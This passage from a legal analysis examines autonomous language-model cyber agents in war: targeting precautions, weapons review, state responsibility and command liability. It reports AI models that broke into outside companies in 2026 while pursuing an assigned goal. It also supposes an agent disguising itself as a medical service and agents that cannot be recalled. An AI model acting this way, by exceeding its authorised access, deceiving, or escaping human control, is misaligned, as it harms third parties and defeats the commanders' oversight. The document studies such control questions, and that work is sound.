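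State A's planners would first have to establish that the database belongs to the army and is still in use. They would need to know which machines it shares, what the clinic keeps in the data centre, and how long the clinic could work without it. They would also compare alternatives, such as temporarily blocking access to the database instead of destroying it, or disabling a supply system that isn't housed with civilian systems. The commander might then conclude that a two-day delay in State B's deliveries justifies making the clinic work from paper for three hours, but not the loss of any patient records. Another reasonable commander might accept less disruption.

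Each of those findings can become false while the agent is working.

| Finding before launch | What may change | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| State B's army uses the database | The army leaves, and a food wholesaler takes over the system | The attack must stop because the target is civilian |
| The clinic's records are on separate machines | The data centre moves them onto the army's machines | The agent must suspend the attack until the commander weighs the new harm |
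| The clinic can work from paper for three hours | A nearby hospital closes, and the clinic takes its emergency patients | The agent must suspend the attack for the same reason |
| The delay will help State A's offensive on Friday | State A calls off the offensive | The attack must stop unless the commander identifies another definite advantage |
| The agent can recognise the army's records | The records contradict each other or appear altered | The agent must stop until someone resolves the doubt |

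An agent inside the data centre might detect that the army had left, that the clinic's records had moved, or that the records it was reading did not make sense. It could not detect that a hospital across town had closed or that its own side had cancelled an offensive. Someone would have to tell it about such changes over a working connection, or its permission to attack would have to expire before they became likely. An instruction to stop in case of doubt is therefore insufficient, because it would not make the agent check facts that nobody had told it to consider.

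Margulies makes the most developed argument for assessing matters in advance, but it concerns the right of self-defence rather than the targeting rules. Normally a state that suffers an armed attack considers whether force is necessary after the attack begins. In an all-out cyber attack, he argues, the state may have no time to learn whether its firewalls have worked, so it should be able to test its defences beforehand and set its agents to respond. This doesn't show that a commander can settle the status of a particular database ten days early, and State A, which is planning its own attack, cannot claim the same need for speed.

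Margulies's four proposed precautions are more useful here because he also applies them to targeting. He acknowledges that they are partly proposals for new law.

- **Reconnaissance.** A state must map the adversary's network beforehand where feasible, by spying if necessary. If it cannot, and so cannot be reasonably certain that the agent will avoid excessive harm, using the agent anyway suggests a breach of proportionality.
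- **Coordination.** The agent should not depend on a single model or source. Margulies compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX, in which one faulty sensor could force the aircraft's nose down.
- **Repairs.** The attacker should help to fix unintended damage where it can, perhaps through a neutral body similar to the ICRC.
- **Review.** After each operation, independent reviewers should find out why mistakes happened, and the designers should change the agent accordingly.

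Reconnaissance would help State A most, provided that it continued until the attack. But if State A planted software in State B's networks before the war to keep its map of them current, governments that share France's view of sovereignty would regard that precaution as unlawful. Coordination would catch some errors, but two models given the same outdated record will probably make the same mistake. Margulies concedes that repairs are the least practicable of the four and the furthest from existing law. He would count less harm against an attacker that made prompt repairs. That seems fair only if, before launching the attack, the attacker could reliably expect the repair to work. Even then, restoring a clinic's files would not help a patient it had already turned away.

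### Stale findings and false information

Commanders have always acted on slightly outdated information, but the problem grows with the length of the mission and the number of people who share the network. A bridge stays in place, whereas a data centre's operator can move customers between machines overnight without telling them, let alone an enemy state. Zhou adds that an attack's effects can spread across sectors and borders because the systems are closely connected. State A's estimate of the harm therefore depends on the current arrangements of companies it may not know exist. A more capable agent would notice more of these changes, but it would not have the commander's authority to decide whether the attack was still worthwhile.

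State B can also mislead State A deliberately. The law permits ruses of war, such as decoys and false messages. It prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting trust in a legal protection, for example by pretending to surrender. State B may therefore lawfully set up a decoy database or fill the real one with invented depots. It could even plant false data placing its troops beside a populated town. If State A then attacked the town and hit civilians, State B would arguably not have committed perfidy, because its troops had not pretended to be civilians. State B would find it much harder to reconcile planting that data with its duty to protect its own population from the effects of attacks.

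By 2013, before language-model agents existed, lawyers were asking whether routine cyber deception would leave attackers with too little reliable information to follow the targeting rules. The rules still apply when the enemy uses deception, so an attacker that cannot trust its information has to verify more or hold back. Verification is especially difficult for an agent working alone, because it checks the commander's findings against a network that the enemy may control.

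Deception by the agent can also make an otherwise lawful attack unlawful. The first Tallinn Manual records a majority view that deceiving a computer could amount to perfidy and a minority view that the deception had to work on a human mind. It gives the example of killing an enemy commander by deceiving the computer that controls the commander's pacemaker. An agent free to choose its methods might pose as a medical service to get past a security check. If that deception led to someone's death, the operation could be perfidious even if State A's commander had validated the target correctly. State A's commander would therefore have to rule out such disguises before launch.

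### Best efforts and the case for an unsupervised attack

How strict these duties are depends partly on whether they require a result or an effort. A state breaches an obligation of result if the required outcome does not occur. Due diligence is a standard of care that requires a state to use the means available to it to manage a risk, but not to succeed. One reading of the law of armed conflict treats several rules as due diligence duties, including precautions in attack, the duty to ensure that others respect the law, and weapons review. On this reading, states must make their best efforts to prevent unintended violations from the time they design or buy an agent until its mission ends.

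For State A, this means training its commanders, giving them access to lawyers and engineers, gathering detailed intelligence and setting firm limits on the agent. It must also take feasible steps to restrain companies and civilian hackers under its authority, and to stop supplying agents to an ally that uses them unlawfully. Article 58 requires State B, as the defender, to protect its civilians from the effects of attacks as far as feasible, and the ICRC urges states to separate military from civilian systems where they can. UNIDIR leaves open whether this duty requires strict physical separation. State B's carelessness would not release State A from its own obligations.

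The due diligence reading suits autonomous agents because the violations people fear most are unintended, and a victim would not have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm. Its weakness is that a state can do its best and still destroy a clinic's records, and it may then have broken no duty of precaution. The result could differ outside the war. If the agent spread from the data centre to a neutral country, State A would be responsible under Buchan's test for the use of force for any foreseeable forcible effects, however careful it had been. "Best efforts" also has little agreed content, because states have published almost nothing about the precautions they take with such agents.

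Supporters of this reading treat live human control as a precaution that states must normally take whenever it would reduce the risk to civilians. They accept an attack without it only if all of these conditions are met:

1. The commander has validated a specific military target before the attack.
2. The agent can easily identify that target from technical data.
3. The target has no connection to civilian infrastructure.
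4. The environment is static and predictable, so that planners can rule out any effect on civilians with certainty.
5. The agent's behaviour is predictable, reliable and explainable.
6. The agent suspends or abandons the attack in case of doubt.

Some lawyers think Stuxnet would have qualified under this reading if it had been used in a war, but its supporters expect few other attacks to qualify, because most networks carry both civilian and military traffic. State A's plan does not qualify, because the clinic uses the same data centre.

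These conditions are stricter than the treaty's wording. Article 57 requires feasible verification, not certainty, and the proportionality rule assumes that some lawful attacks will harm civilians. The list is therefore more convincing as a description of when a commander can safely do without live control than as the outer limit of the law, which Jensen would presumably reject. In practice, an isolated military network is the most likely to meet the conditions, but it is also where operators would find live control hardest to maintain. If such a network also served a military hospital, an attacker might be unable to meet the conditions or to supply the human control that would replace them.

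The ICRC has asked states to consider whether existing law provides enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber tools or needs additional limits. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published draft guidance on the wider law of wartime cyber operations on 1 April 2026, and Zhou wrote that the process aimed to produce a final version by the end of the year. Under the existing rules, State A's safest course would be to let the agent search but not attack. Once the agent had found the database, the commander could recheck the facts and decide whether to proceed. If the agent could not report back, State A would have to find another target or give up the attack.

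## Legal review before an agent is fielded

State A should check whether its forces may lawfully use an agent at all before its commander considers using it against a particular database. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field the agent if every normal use would be unlawful, but reviewers can approve it with conditions if only some uses would be.

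The Protocol's drafters left the legal review of new weapons to each state. Some governments had wanted an international body to do it, but the idea attracted little support, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The duty applies in peacetime and begins before a working weapon exists. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a buyer must carry out its own review even if another government has already approved the product. The buyer may plan to use it differently, and the seller's claims about its accuracy may not prove true in practice. Software made for domestic police work needs a review once the government sees a military use for it.

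### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Israel and the United States are not. They would have a legal duty to review new weapons only if that duty had become customary law. The best evidence that it has is the number of ratifications and a similar duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But Buchan notes that fewer than 20 states are known to review new weapons, so most parties probably ignore the rule. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

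Buchan finds a better basis in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the ICRC also relies on. It requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and a state can hardly keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield without checking what its weapons do. The resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it arises only shortly before fielding and covers only the law of armed conflict. The UN Human Rights Committee has suggested the right to life as a further basis. According to the law journal *JUSTICE*, the Committee treats legal review of new weapons as one way to protect that right, although its comments do not bind states.

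### Which cyber agents need a review

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so each state uses its own definitions. A weapon is usually an instrument that can carry out an attack. Means of warfare also include equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability, and a method is the general way a force uses its weapons or equipment. An agent built to wreck machinery is a weapon under almost any definition. Whether an agent that only disables or deletes data is a weapon depends on what the state counts as an attack.

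Some lawyers doubt that any cyber tool is a weapon. Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt argue that a cyber tool does not itself cause harm, because it gives instructions to a computer, whose response does the damage. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two Australian specialists in weapons review, describe this argument in Liivoja and Väljataga's collection. On this view the tool is only a method of warfare. Parties to the Protocol would still have to review the method, but usually as a broad category of operations rather than tool by tool. Other states would probably have no legal duty to review it. The argument has had little practical effect on Britain and the United States, which appear to treat cyber tools as methods but still accept that the tools should have a full weapons review.

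Espionage tools usually fall outside legal review. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that reviews do not cover cyber tools intended for use below the threshold of armed conflict. Tattersall and Copeland would normally exclude the reconnaissance that gets an agent into a network, even in wartime, but would include the agent's search for a target once it is inside. Buchan similarly thinks surveillance systems need a review if they supply information for targeting, as Israel's Lavender and Gospel do by suggesting people and buildings to attack.

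These distinctions work less well for software than for most equipment. Tattersall and Copeland point out that code that wipes an enemy computer can closely resemble code that an agent uses to remove itself, yet only the first would normally need a review. With a language-model agent, the difference between spying and sabotage may be one line of instructions. The program in Buchan's example is sent to copy data but deletes it. An intelligence service might have a sound legal reason not to review such a program, and nobody would then have examined its capacity for damage. Copeland has proposed a "functional" approach, which Goussac and Liivoja support, in which reviewers would ask whether international law regulates anything the software can do, regardless of its label. This goes further than many readings of Article 36, but it is the only published approach that deals properly with an agent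 of this kind.

### The nine-part review

Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure. Tattersall and Copeland adapted ICRC guidance into a review with nine parts:

1. Technical experts describe the agent's design and performance, including how it spreads, how it causes harm, what it decides by itself and how people can override it.
2. The reviewers establish its normal or expected use.
3. They decide whether it is a new weapon, means or method, and which components they must examine.
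4. They look for any treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts it.
5. They apply the general rules against unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons and severe environmental damage, as well as proportionality and other wartime rules where relevant.
6. They consider other international law, such as neutrality and human rights.
7. They consider the public interest and the Martens Clause, which invokes "principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case.
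8. If necessary, they check domestic law.
9. They approve the agent, approve it with conditions or refuse approval.

How much a review finds can depend on which components it covers. A state could examine everything integral to the agent's normal use, only the parts that directly enable combat, or only those that engage a legal duty. Tattersall and Copeland also suggest borrowing from aviation and car safety, where engineers classify software by the harm its failure could cause. This approach seems best for an autonomous agent, since it would cover the code that spreads the agent and any code left behind. The OpenAI models that broke into outside companies in 2026 did their harm in the steps leading to a goal, so a review limited to the final action would have missed it.

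No treaty specifically bans autonomous cyber agents, although some existing rules may apply. Vestner and Borgesano suggest that a cyber tool could count as a booby trap if an apparently harmless act sets it off. Checking an agent against the general rules takes much more work. A conventional review presumes that soldiers will use a lawful weapon lawfully, so it concentrates on the weapon itself. Tattersall and Copeland argue that reviewers must drop this presumption when software carries out part of the targeting, and must also conduct a "use" review to find out whether the agent can follow the targeting rules in its expected role.

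That requires a measurable standard. For example, a state might require the agent to be 98 or 99 per cent certain that an object is a military objective. The law requires reasonable judgement, not a specific percentage, so Tattersall and Copeland expect states to set the figure above the legal minimum for some time. They accept that no current algorithm can assess proportionality as a person does. A state can largely avoid this problem by approving the agent only for attacks that carry little or no risk to civilians. For State A, that would exclude attacks on the shared data centre.

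Tattersall and Copeland propose testing in five stages. Reviewers check the code that expresses legal limits and the training data, then run the agent against a copy of the target device. They next test it in a cyber range (a simulated network), and then in a range connected to a scale model of the physical equipment. The last test is in a live environment, probably without the component that causes damage. An agent that fails goes back for redesign or retraining. Not every agent can go through all five stages, and Vestner and Borgesano warn that realistic simulations are hard to build. A live test that reached foreign computers could also violate another state's sovereignty.

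Lawyers disagree about whether good test results are enough to approve an agent. Tattersall and Copeland think reviewers can approve an agent they don't fully understand if they can predict its effects. In their view, the law does not require an explanation of how software reaches a decision. Buchan is more demanding, and thinks a system's success at distinguishing soldiers from civilians may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain it. Tattersall and Copeland are probably right about the law, but Buchan's worry is serious for cyber operations. Good results on a test network are weak evidence of how an agent will perform on an enemy network that differs in unknown ways, and an explanation would help reviewers judge whether the success will carry over.

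The agent's classification may also affect whether State A can lawfully route it through a neutral state's networks. Doing so may breach the 1907 ban on moving munitions across neutral territory if State A calls the agent a weapon. If State A instead calls it a method of warfare, State A can arguably rely on a separate rule that allows communications to cross that territory.

The Martens Clause is the least settled part of the review. On the broadest reading, public conscience could make a weapon unlawful even if it satisfied every other rule, which would cast doubt on the legality of any system that kills without close human control. Many states read the clause as only preserving customary law. Buchan treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules and finds that state practice does not support the broad reading. Tattersall and Copeland recommend, as good policy, that reviewers at least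 record serious public objections.

### Questions that autonomy adds

In the ICRC's *What do I mean by AI-related techniques and tools?* (2019), Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School listed sixteen concerns that reviewers of AI-enabled weapons might consider, without claiming that the law already requires them to consider every one. Several of these concerns overlap with ordinary testing, but a few would change what reviewers ask of a cyber agent.

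Reconstructability means that investigators can work out afterwards what the system received, what it did and who chose its components. Lewis suggests that the record should be good enough for a court. Such a record is hard to obtain from a covert agent, which may never report back. Erasing the agent could make this harder still. Stuxnet's code remained on thousands of computers that it was never meant to damage, and Tattersall and Copeland suggest that reviewers might require an agent to erase itself from such machines. This safeguard is sensible, but an agent that erases everything also destroys the evidence of its mistakes. Before approving an agent, reviewers would have to decide which records must survive and where the state will keep them.

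Lewis also asks whether a state can set thresholds at which the system must shut down or undergo another review, and whether the state can prevent continued use after a critical safety feature degrades. For State A's agent, losing the ability to recognise medical systems would be an obvious threshold. Reviewers would need to know whether the agent can detect that loss itself, because its operators may be out of contact.

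Improvisation is harder to deal with because language-model agents improvise by design, and a complete ban would remove the main reason to use one. Lewis wants reviewers to establish "sufficient limitations" on it and, where necessary, prohibitions. Reviewers would therefore have to separate acceptable choices, such as the order in which to search machines in an approved network, from unacceptable ones, such as entering a supplier's network because it is an easier route.

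Lewis uses the term "normative inversion" to describe software that starts from the wrong legal presumption. In case of doubt, the law presumes that people are civilians, and it makes a similar presumption about objects normally used for civilian purposes. An agent that treated every unidentified system as hostile until it found proof of civilian use would reverse the second presumption. Testers could miss this flaw if every machine in the test network were clearly labeled.

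### Changes after approval

A review describes a system at one moment, and its conclusions hold only while the system behaves in much the same way. That is a fair assumption for an artillery shell but less so for a cyber agent, because developers patch agents and adapt them to new targets, and some agents keep learning in use. An agent built on a commercial language model may also change when the supplier replaces the model. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying military AI to buying a service rather than goods, and a review procedure that ends when the system is fielded does not suit that kind of purchase.

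Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so the legal question is when a change makes an old weapon new. Under the Tallinn Manual, significant changes require another review, but minor changes that do not affect operational effects do not. Vestner and Borgesano would extend this rule to AI. Buchan similarly looks for a "material change". Britain's published policy refers to any change in a system's use or capability. Tattersall and Copeland would require a new review for anything more than trivial adaptation, but would leave states to decide what is trivial.

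| Change to an approved agent | Published answer |
|---|---|
| It uses an updated way into the same network, with the same effect | Tattersall and Copeland: a state may decide that it is not new |
| It spreads differently, causes harm differently or has a new target | Tattersall and Copeland: further review |
| Software that defended its own network can now hack back | Buchan: new review |
| It has learned in use | Tattersall and Copeland: new review if the adaptation is more than trivial |
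| The state's legal obligations have changed | Buchan: new review |

Australia's 2024 guide goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life, including their time in service. Buchan rejects continuous review because Article 36 covers only new weapons, which is a convincing reading of the treaty. In practice, however, the two approaches differ less than they seem to, because Buchan's test also depends on regular monitoring, even if it requires fewer formal reviews. Without monitoring, a state cannot know whether learning has materially changed an agent. Tattersall and Copeland add that many modifications make a weapon more accurate and so easier to use lawfully. That is a reason to make reviews quick, but reviewers still need evidence that accuracy has improved.

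None of these tests gives a clear answer when a supplier replaces the model. The agent's purpose, target and instructions may stay the same while its choices change in ways that no list of modifications would show. The supplier may also hold most of the relevant test data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets can prevent suppliers from sharing it. The safest rule would be to presume that a new model is a material change until the state has repeated the important tests. A state could reduce this burden by keeping its own fixed copy of the model, or by requiring the supplier to give notice and keep the approved version available. It would also help to adopt Tattersall and Copeland's proposal that each written approval specify what will trigger another review, when it must take place and who has the authority to conduct it.

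### State practice and recent guidance

In 2021 Tattersall and Copeland counted fourteen states, most of them European, that had publicly acknowledged reviewing weapons. China, Russia, Japan and South Korea had also said so in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Very few states had said that their reviews covered cyber capabilities. Britain and Australia had, and the United States had for those that are weapons or parts of weapons. The US Defense Department's manual adds that not all cyber capabilities are, as the Lieber Institute noted in its article on gaps in the law.

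Sources disagree about whether Israel reviews the legality of new weapons. *JUSTICE* says that Israel, unlike the United States, has not adopted review procedures, but it cites an article from 2002. Buchan quotes a 2016 statement in which Israel called legal review the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. The later statement is better evidence that Israel reviews weapons, but it does not establish that Israel reviews cyber tools.

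Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation and combines this review with the duty to take precautions. Vestner and Borgesano recommend the same for AI systems. The main advantage is that the lawyers know the actual target, which matters for tools made for one operation. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts also accepted that advice from a commander's legal adviser could replace a formal review. Buchan doubts that such advisers will always have the technical help they need to assess complex AI. They may also face pressure to approve a plan that is nearly ready. Central testing followed by a shorter operational review would reduce both problems and still let lawyers consider the actual target.

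The guidance published in 2025 and 2026 has come mainly from scholars. Goussac and Liivoja previewed a longer guide, *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, written with Copeland and others. They advise states to build reviews into faster procurement, and to let a finding of illegality override any military or policy advice in favour of a system. Vestner and Borgesano call for greater diligence with systems that learn. Buchan wants reviewers to give commanders practical conditions of use. In his example, a self-driving vehicle with a machine gun identifies people accurately at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed in bad weather, and the reviewers would turn those results into a checklist. A checklist for a cyber agent might limit the agent to the types of network in which it had passed its tests.

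### Secrecy and unexpected use

When a state's review finds a weapon lawful, that finding does not bind other states, according to the Protocol's drafting record, which Lewis cites. Outsiders can rarely check the reasoning, because governments keep most reviews secret to protect their capabilities. Buchan reports that this secrecy has led to doubts about whether some states conduct rigorous reviews, or any at all. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures, and Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state can be open about its process even when it cannot reveal a result. Such openness would show whether a state has competent reviewers and a rule for software updates, but not whether the reviewers had approved a dangerous agent.

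Buchan thinks that reviewers may have to limit an AI system to defence, to stable environments or to constant human control where the technical evidence is poor. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, they may have to refuse approval. This advice is hard to follow when a ministry has already spent heavily on an agent. The same government usually develops the agent, reviews it and keeps the result secret, so a reviewer who resists pressure to approve it gets little outside support.

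Article 36 also covers only normal or expected use. The drafters did not require states to foresee every misuse, because almost any weapon can be misused. This limit suits a rifle, or a cyber tool that works against one model of industrial controller, much better than it suits a general-purpose agent, which an operator can put to a new use by typing a new instruction. Reviewers could approve an agent only for particular tasks and types of target, so that any other use would need separate approval.

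Enemy interference should not count as misuse in this sense. Buchan warns that an adversary could hack an AI system and change its behaviour, or disguise a civilian object so that the system identifies it as a military one. An armed force should expect both in war, so reviewers need to test an agent against opponents trying to make it fail.

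## Attribution and responsibility when an agent chose the action

An agent that has passed its legal review can still do something its operators never wanted. Suppose State A's agent reaches the shared data centre and wipes the clinic's patient records, against the commander's orders. State B's investigators would try to identify the machines, people or group that carried out the operation (technical attribution). Its lawyers would ask whether the operation counts as State A's act (legal attribution). A prosecutor would ask whether the commander, or anyone else, committed a crime. State A might owe State B compensation even if nobody in its armed forces committed a crime.

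### Tracing an agent to its operators

Investigators are rarely certain who carried out a cyber operation. They look for familiar methods, servers that a known group has used before, and a motive. In Liivoja and Väljataga's collection, the international lawyer Abhimanyu George Jain describes technical attribution as an art rather than a science. The result depends on the time available, the standard of proof and the body making the judgement. Investigators are usually more confident about how an attack worked than about who ordered it and why.

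Guarino expected autonomous agents to make attribution harder. They would work for long periods without supervision, and their makers might not know beforehand which technique an agent would use, or even which system it would attack. He concluded that agents offer military leaders "the broadest possible extent of plausible deniability".

Autonomy may well help a government deny that an agent was its own. Csernatoni and Pawlak give the civilian example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Identity and authorship become much harder to trace when machines act at that scale for so few people. But autonomous tools can also leave more evidence than a careful human team would. For example, the system behind the attack that Google reported in November 2026 was fast but noisy.

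A government might instead admit that the agent was its own but deny choosing the target. That defence depends on law rather than forensics, and it has little legal support.

### Tool or "state agent"

International lawyers use "state agent" for a person whose conduct counts as the state's. Guarino thought it reasonable to extend the term to software that makes its own decisions based on its assigned task and its understanding of its environment. He also doubted that the people who made such a program could be held responsible for everything it did.

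Because he views agents as tools, Samuli Haataja reaches the opposite answer in his chapter of the 2021 collection. One of his examples is Mayhem, an automated system that defended its own server while attacking others. Its developers were "often surprised" by its decisions about whether to repair particular flaws, but they had set its goal and supplied every technique it used. Haataja considers that enough to link them to the result, even when they cannot foresee each step.

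Haataja then imagines a state that gives software legal personality under its own law, perhaps to distance itself from what the software does. The idea has some precedent in a 2016 European Parliament report, which proposed that lawmakers consider the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Haataja finds that this would make no difference, because international law treats a body that depends completely on a state as an organ of that state, whatever domestic law calls it. State A would therefore be responsible for the clinic's records whether its agent was a tool or a legal person. Guarino's term gives victims nothing they need, and it could do some harm if officials used it to present an agent's choices as somebody else's.

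### When the agent's conduct is the state's act

The main rules are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. States and courts widely accept much of the text as customary law, although it is not a treaty. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, unless the state has a recognised justification such as self-defence.

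Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its army and intelligence services, to that state, whatever the rank of the person involved. If State A's army launched the agent, the operation is State A's act. Haataja extends this to the officials who bought, designed or programmed the software.

Article 5 covers companies and other bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Tallinn Manual's examples include a private company legally authorised to conduct an offensive operation against another state. The August 2026 American memorandum on cyber operations by approved companies could produce such cases.

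Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ or an empowered body remains the state's act even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys orders, provided it was acting in an official capacity. Lawyers often cite the *Caire* case of 1929, in which Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a French boarding-house keeper in Mexico City, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible even if they had acted against orders, because they wore uniform and used army premises. The Tallinn Manual applies the same rule to members of a cyber unit who defy orders. It also applies the rule to a company that hacks back when the state has authorised it only to block attacks on government networks, because the company is still defending those networks.

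The commander's order to spare the clinic therefore does not help State A. Haataja points out that attribution under Article 7 depends on whether the official who used the agent was acting with apparent authority, not on whether the agent exceeded its instructions. Cases where officials misuse an agent for private ends are harder, because software carries no visible sign of official authority, such as a uniform. Haataja imagines an official who alters Stuxnet to also sabotage an Iranian company that competes with the official's family business. An outsider would see the same methods and servers as in the rest of the operation, and would probably conclude that the state was behind both. Attributing both to the state seems fair, since the state that builds such a weapon is in the best position to guard it.

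### Proxies

States often leave cyber operations to contractors, criminals or patriotic hackers. Article 8 attributes the conduct of private persons to a state if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In *Nicaragua* it held that American training, money, supplies and intelligence for the contra rebels were not enough to attribute the rebels' conduct to the United States, which would have had to control the particular operations in which the violations occurred. The court confirmed this "effective control" standard in *Bosnian Genocide* in 2007.

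The Tallinn Manual states that a state does not control an operation if it gives malware to a group that then uses it as the group sees fit. Autonomous agents make this gap in state responsibility more serious. A group that received ordinary malware still needed the skill to use it, which limited what the group could achieve. A capable agent supplies much of that skill. A state could give one to a hostile group, let the group choose the victims, and avoid responsibility for the attacks. Supplying the agent might still breach other rules, but the victim would have to argue a different and usually weaker case.

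James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the articles, thought that a state that gives vague instructions may be responsible for acts incidental to the task or conceivably within its terms. Article 7 does not apply to these groups, so the state is responsible for conduct that was incidental to the mission but not for conduct clearly beyond it. In one of the Tallinn Manual's examples, a company loses access to the server it planned to use and switches to one in a third country. The state that controls the operation is responsible for the switch. If the company also steals a business rival's data from that server, the state is not responsible for the theft.

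Haataja concludes that almost anything an agent does will be incidental to its mission, because software cannot act outside its programming. This is convincing for a fixed program but not for an agent built on a language model. Its behaviour comes partly from training unrelated to the mission, and it can violate a written instruction while its code runs exactly as designed. A better reason to hold the state responsible is that the agent was still pursuing the goal it was given. If a state's contractor had set the task that led OpenAI's models to break into outside companies in 2026, the break-ins would probably have been incidental to the mission under this test. The state's responsibility would be much harder to establish if an enemy had hijacked the agent and used it for another purpose.

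The Tallinn Manual also counts the ability to stop an operation as part of effective control, but it may be impossible to stop an agent once it is inside a closed network. Haataja answers that the state only needs to control the group when the group programs and launches the agent. Requiring control after launch would reward states for using agents that nobody can recall.

Article 11 also makes a state responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. This rarely helps victims of covert operations. Officials' remarks to journalists about Stuxnet, for instance, did not amount to adoption by the United States.

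### Attribution without a breach

Even if State B proves that State A's agent wiped the records, it must still show that State A broke a rule. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of fault and leave each rule to determine whether fault is needed, so an accidental wipe could violate State B's sovereignty without being an unlawful intervention.

The wartime duty of precautions is the hardest rule for State B to rely on, because State A may have satisfied it by doing its best. State B would then know who was responsible for the operation but have no remedy under that rule. The link between a state and an agent's act is fairly secure when the state's own forces use the agent, although Guarino worried that the agent's independence would break it. That independence matters more when deciding whether the state broke a rule, because it makes harm easier to describe as something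 nobody could have expected.

### What a commander answers for

Criminal responsibility requires more than state responsibility does. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge. A commander can be guilty if they launch an agent knowing that it will attack a clinic, but not if they have no reason to doubt the agent. Jain's difficult case is a soldier who has some reason to expect an unlawful attack but is not certain of it. Lawyers call it a "responsibility gap" when this uncertainty leaves no one to convict.

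Jain thinks ordinary court practice narrows the gap. Judges seldom have a confession, so they infer intent from conduct and circumstances. In the *Ntaganda* case, the court asked whether a reasonable person could have believed that the people under attack were fighters. By similar reasoning, a commander who had seen an agent repeatedly attack hospital systems in tests could hardly deny knowing what it would do in the field. The accused can rebut this inference, which holds only if the unlawful attack was virtually certain. Jain adds that the court is most likely to take such cases because it concentrates on grave and large-scale crimes.

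A prosecutor must also identify the perpetrator beyond reasonable doubt. Jain argues that courts apply this standard less strictly than its reputation suggests, and cites research finding that American juries often convict when they think guilt is only 50 to 75 per cent likely. He does not endorse the practice. It would be especially unsuitable for cyber trials, where the technical evidence may already be uncertain.

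Command responsibility is a separate route to conviction. It makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, even if they did not order them. The Rome Statute requires three main elements:

1. The commander had effective control over the subordinates.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so.
3. The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation.

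Command responsibility clearly applies when soldiers use an agent to commit crimes and their commander does nothing. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, in the 2021 collection, go further and treat the agent as the subordinate. They argue that control depends on whether the commander can monitor, correct and stop the agent. On their view, commanders could not plead ignorance of the technology, and a defect seen in training or reported in the press could put them on notice. If an agent in a closed network were about to commit a crime and nobody could recall it, the commander might have to warn the enemy that it was there.

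These are sensible duties, but a court may not accept the theory behind them. Command responsibility depends on a crime by someone else, and software lacks the guilty mind that a crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that a wrongful act is enough, since the commander's own offence is neglect of duty. The Rome Statute, however, refers to crimes by "forces" and requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. The theory also works least well for the most autonomous agents, because the less a commander can supervise an agent, the weaker the evidence of effective control.

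None of this applies to a commander who could not have foreseen the act. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that nobody can expect a commander to predict every reaction of an adaptive agent in an unfamiliar network, but suggest that a reasonable commander might not have launched it there. An inquiry into blame should focus on the decision to launch, because it is the last decision that a person certainly made.

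For the cases that remain, Jain argues that prosecution is inappropriate as well as difficult, because the cause is more likely to be poor training, design or policy than one person's wickedness. He compares these cases to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor found that the targeting process had failed, but did not think the pilots or senior leaders should face criminal responsibility. The comparison suits honest mistakes. It is less reassuring if a state has repeatedly used an agent it knows to be unpredictable, since each commander could blame the system and a court might never judge the people who chose it.

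### Marks in the code

Guarino assumed that military robots would carry national markings, as drones do. He suggested that any future treaty on cyber warfare should similarly provide a way to identify software agents, perhaps through compulsory signatures or watermarks in their code. The marks would help distinguish military from civilian agents, and he hoped they would also make planners more careful.

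The states most likely to comply are those that already accept responsibility for their operations. Criminal groups would ignore the requirement, as would governments that use agents because they can deny using them, so the absence of a mark would prove nothing. The presence of a mark might not prove much either, because marks can be forged. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) describes how the spying program Flame used forged certificates to make false Windows updates appear to come from Microsoft. A forged national mark could be worse than none if it led a victim to retaliate against the wrong country. Well-designed digital signatures are hard to forge while the signing key stays secret, but they do not stop someone with a copy of the software from removing the mark. If an agent writes new programs as it works, a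 mark on its original code would not automatically appear on them.

The strongest reason to expect little from the proposal to mark agents is that states want to keep their operations secret. A mark that outsiders can read would help defenders recognise an agent and block it. The ICRC's digital emblem has better prospects because hospitals want to be recognised. A state might accept a hidden mark that only it could reveal, and use it to prove that an agent was or was not its own, but the state would then decide when to reveal it.

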